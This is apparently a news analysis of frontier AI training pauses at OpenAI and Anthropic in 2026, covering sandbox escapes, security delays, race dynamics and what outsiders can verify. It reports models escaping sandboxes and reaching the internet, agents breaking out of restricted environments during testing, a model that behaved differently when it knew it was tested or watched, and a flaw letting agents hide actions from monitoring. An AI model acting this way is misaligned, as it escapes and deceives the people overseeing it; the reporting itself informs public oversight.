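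OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. By OpenAI's own account, it stopped reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, usually after pre-training.)

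The pause didn't settle whether the next model was safe. Rodriguez says that in about half the safety tests GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI began releasing it in early September.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it also stopped using those models internally. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used, cut off internet access and resumed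 training on 1 October.

Eleven days is short even for this industry, and OpenAI had a practical reason to pause, since it could hardly train safely in an environment that its own agents could leave. If the two-week pause in August was equally complete, OpenAI lost about three and a half weeks of training in total. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pauses evidently didn't stop it from competing.

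### Anthropic's six-week delay

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training its next frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It warned that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. The headline overstates what happened, since Anthropic postponed a run that it had not yet started.

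On 30 November Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic had moved the start of the training run from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

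Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving staff may slow the company more than the delay does, because they will still be away from the capability teams in January.

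Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt. If a new model made research 20% faster than the previous one, Anthropic would lose less than three days of progress per generation by waiting. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Developers would lose more progress, but none would gain an advantage over the others.

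Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In his essay he gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined, since the first reason would then no longer apply.

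The worry about authoritarian states matches one outcome of a race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the race model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't stop it. Gan's model suggests that fewer chips would still slow the sprint, so export controls could gain time without changing what the laggard wants.

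Rivals released many models around the time of the delay. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, seven from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the conditions for this comparison and that the two models cost the same per token.

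These releases don't show how much the delay set Anthropic back, because the companies trained the models before it could have had any effect. A run that starts in January instead of November would normally take about three months, followed by post-training and safety tests. Any setback will therefore become visible in spring 2027 at the earliest, when rivals may be selling a new generation of models while Anthropic is not.

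### What can outsiders check?

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The blog still argues that the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The prospectus statement is the best public evidence for the delay, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was or whether the company would have been ready in November anyway.

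A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would use the time and the chips for post-training as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. Both were guessing, but the first raised a real difficulty, because a developer always has other work for its chips. Delaying one run can therefore set it back much less than stopping all training for the same number of weeks.

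Test scores can't settle the matter. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points, while the confidence interval for a single model can be more than ten points wide. Watching data centres from outside doesn't help much either. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Satellites could count missiles, by contrast, which is partly why arms control treaties could limit them.

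Evaluators inside the companies could see more if they stayed long enough and had the right access. METR's stay at Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the postponed run had been due to start. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.
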